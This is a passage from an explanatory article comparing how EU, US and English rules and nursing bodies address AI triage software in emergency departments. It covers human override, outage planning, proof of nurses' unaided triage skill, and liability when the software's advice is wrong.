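Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose other measures. A second server would be an acceptable form of redundancy, but it would not help a nurse whose hospital network had failed.

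Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This article comes closest to requiring a human fallback, because current skill and authority to disagree are two of the five conditions for one.

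A regulator could reasonably argue that a nurse who can't triage without the system isn't competent to oversee it. A hospital could reply that overseeing software is a different skill, and that a certificate from the supplier's training course is enough. The article doesn't settle this or mention any test of unaided performance.

Cybersecurity law more clearly requires planning for outages. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires most large and medium-sized healthcare providers to have business continuity measures, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. These would keep a department operating after a cyberattack, but the directive does not specify who must be able to choose between triage levels 2 and 3.

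### When US law treats triage software as a medical device

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued in January. The guidance is not binding, but a supplier that ignores it risks selling an unauthorised device. Software has to meet all four conditions in the law to be exempt. The right-hand column applies these conditions to triage, which the FDA does not do itself.

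| Condition | How a generative triage system would fare |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Meets it with single readings taken on arrival, but not if it interprets an ECG tracing or tracks hourly readings |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Meets it if it uses symptoms, history and ordinary test results |
| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Doubtful if it proposes one level |
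| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Probably fails, because triage is urgent |

Registered nurses count as health professionals under the guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). A patient is not a health professional, so a kiosk that advised the woman directly would fail the third condition. The first condition affects the repeated waiting-room checks suggested earlier. Software that repeatedly checked everyone's pulse and oxygen level would probably be a device, but a nurse doing the same round with a printed card would not raise the issue.

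The fourth condition is the most important for triage. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. That is plausible, though the experiments described earlier provide little evidence on it.

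Several of the FDA's examples resemble triage. Software is a device if it detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm, identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood tests, or uses a stroke algorithm to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre. Software that chooses a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury is also a device, although the same function for chronic back pain can be exempt from enforcement.

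None of these examples is a general triage tool. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". At a March town hall, an FDA official explained that an acute-care setting doesn't by itself make software a device, and that predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't always make it one either (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

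A system that suggests ESI levels is probably a device, even though the FDA has not said so in these examples. A supplier could use this uncertainty to argue otherwise, on the grounds that most patients at levels 3 to 5 can safely wait. But the decision is time-critical for every patient, because the software has to find the urgent ones before anyone knows who can wait.

Under the FDA's guidance, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules merely because the software gives a single answer. The software must still meet the other conditions, including independent review. This policy fits the woman with the jaw discomfort poorly, because both level 2 and level 3 are defensible at first sight.

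At the town hall, the official said that software using a language model may still qualify for the exemption if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the development data and test results in plain language, and that the software show relevant patient facts and missing inputs. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device, even though the decision is not urgent, because the user cannot see which inputs it used or what most influenced its recommendations. A language model's fluent explanation of its advice about a toothache would not necessarily give the user that information.

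The exemption is based on clinicians relying mainly on their own judgement, but the FDA assesses the software's intended use and design, not the nurse. The agency may ask a supplier for usability tests, but it doesn't specifically recommend any kind. Even a good usability test would show only that nurses could review a suggestion, not that they could triage without one. Neither the exemption nor device status by itself obliges a hospital to check whether its nurses can triage without the software.

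### US rules on hospital outages

The rules on outages apply to the hospital. Medicare's emergency preparedness rule requires hospitals to have an emergency plan, hold regular staff training and exercises, and demonstrate that staff know the emergency procedures. The Joint Commission, a major US hospital accreditor, also requires hospitals to plan for continued operations. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires backups, a recovery plan and a way to continue critical processes that protect electronic health information during an emergency.

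A hospital can meet these obligations without measuring triage accuracy. The federal contingency guide discussed earlier goes further by calling for tests and unannounced drills, but it is only guidance and was written for the loss of electronic records.

The US Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act requires Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments to offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes asking for care, so a hospital can't turn everyone away when its AI triage system is down. Triage alone doesn't satisfy that duty, but someone still has to decide who gets examined first.

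### England's safety standards

England has separate standards for the maker of health software (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys it (DCB0160). The 2018 versions require each to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably trained and registered clinician, and to keep a hazard log and a safety case. The log lists ways the software could harm patients and what the maker or hospital will do about them.

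This approach fits triage well because it covers how a particular department uses the software. A hospital could record "the system is unavailable" as one hazard, with unaided triage as its control, and "the system gives a plausible wrong level" as another, with the nurse-first order as one control. The safety officer should ask for evidence that these controls work, which could include the 60-case test proposed earlier.

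But the standards do not require that test. A department might list "the nurse will use clinical judgement" as its control and never check whether that judgement is still good. The quality of the safety case depends heavily on the officer and on whether managers will delay a purchase when the evidence is weak.

NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn conversations into clinical notes, tells organisations to comply with these standards, train users and have clinicians review the output. The guidance is useful for a triage system that writes summaries, but it was not written for one that proposes an urgency level.

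### What nursing bodies expect

The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics says that technology adds to a nurse's knowledge and skill but does not replace them, and it holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system fails. The association took a similar position in its 2022 statement on AI. This leaves the decision with the nurse, but expecting the nurse to take responsibility for the result is unfair if the hospital controls the staffing, training and software.

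The Emergency Nurses Association's statement on triage qualifications calls for specific triage education, supervised experience and assessment of competence. Of the rules and statements described here, it comes closest to requiring proof that a nurse can triage without AI. When every nurse triaged with a written scale, any assessment of triage competence tested that skill. A department that lets nurses see the AI's suggestions during the assessment no longer tests it, but breaks no explicit rule about AI.

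| Rules or guidance | Person who can override | Plan for outages | Proof of unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Resilience required; a backup plan is optional | Not explicit; overseers must be competent |
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Clinician must not have to rely mainly on the advice | Not covered | Not covered |
| US hospital preparedness rules | Not covered | Required | Knowledge of procedures, not triage accuracy |
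| English safety standards | Depends on the hazards identified | Depends on the hazards identified | Possible as evidence, but not prescribed |
| Nursing bodies' statements | Nurse remains accountable for the decision | Nurse remains accountable during a failure | Triage competence expected; testing without AI not specified |

As expected, these rules leave a gap around the nurse's ability to triage without AI. This is partly because product law regulates software and preparedness law regulates hospital operations, so neither necessarily covers the nurse's skill. Another reason is that these departments have no accepted test of unaided triage, and a poor mandatory test could waste nurses' time and give false reassurance. A regulator could start with a lighter duty, such as requiring hospitals to record the triage level the nurse assigns before showing the AI's suggestion, and to report what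 they find.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong?

Suppose the system proposes level 4 for the woman with jaw discomfort, the nurse accepts it, and the patient has a heart attack in the waiting room. In the US and England, a negligence claim would generally depend on whether the nurse acted as a reasonably competent nurse would have and, if not, whether that failure caused the harm. Following the system's suggestion would not automatically be a defence, though it might matter if the supplier had hidden a known fault or if the nurse had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

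An injured patient would usually claim against the hospital, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. The hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it removed the second nurse from the desk or ignored earlier reports of the same error. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held a hospital trust liable after an emergency receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about how long he would wait. He left and later suffered permanent brain damage. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that an English hospital could not easily avoid responsibility for a triage kiosk by saying no clinician had spoken to the patient.

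Suppliers can be liable too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will not have to prove negligence by the maker, but will normally have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A single wrong triage level would not necessarily mean that a system was defective, since no triage method is always right.

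If the nurse rejects the system's proposed level 4 and chooses level 2, the system's mistake probably causes no harm and gives no grounds for a claim. Rejecting a correct warning is riskier. If the nurse keeps level 3 after the system has proposed level 2, the log will show that the system raised the possibility of a heart attack. The nurse may have had a good reason, and it helps to record it in a few words.

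Testing unaided skill can also create evidence against the hospital. If a nurse fails two tests, works as the only fallback the next week and under-triages a patient during an outage, the patient's lawyer will want the test results. This may tempt managers not to test, but a hospital that relies on nurses to take over without checking whether they can is also open to criticism, and it loses the chance to prevent such injuries.
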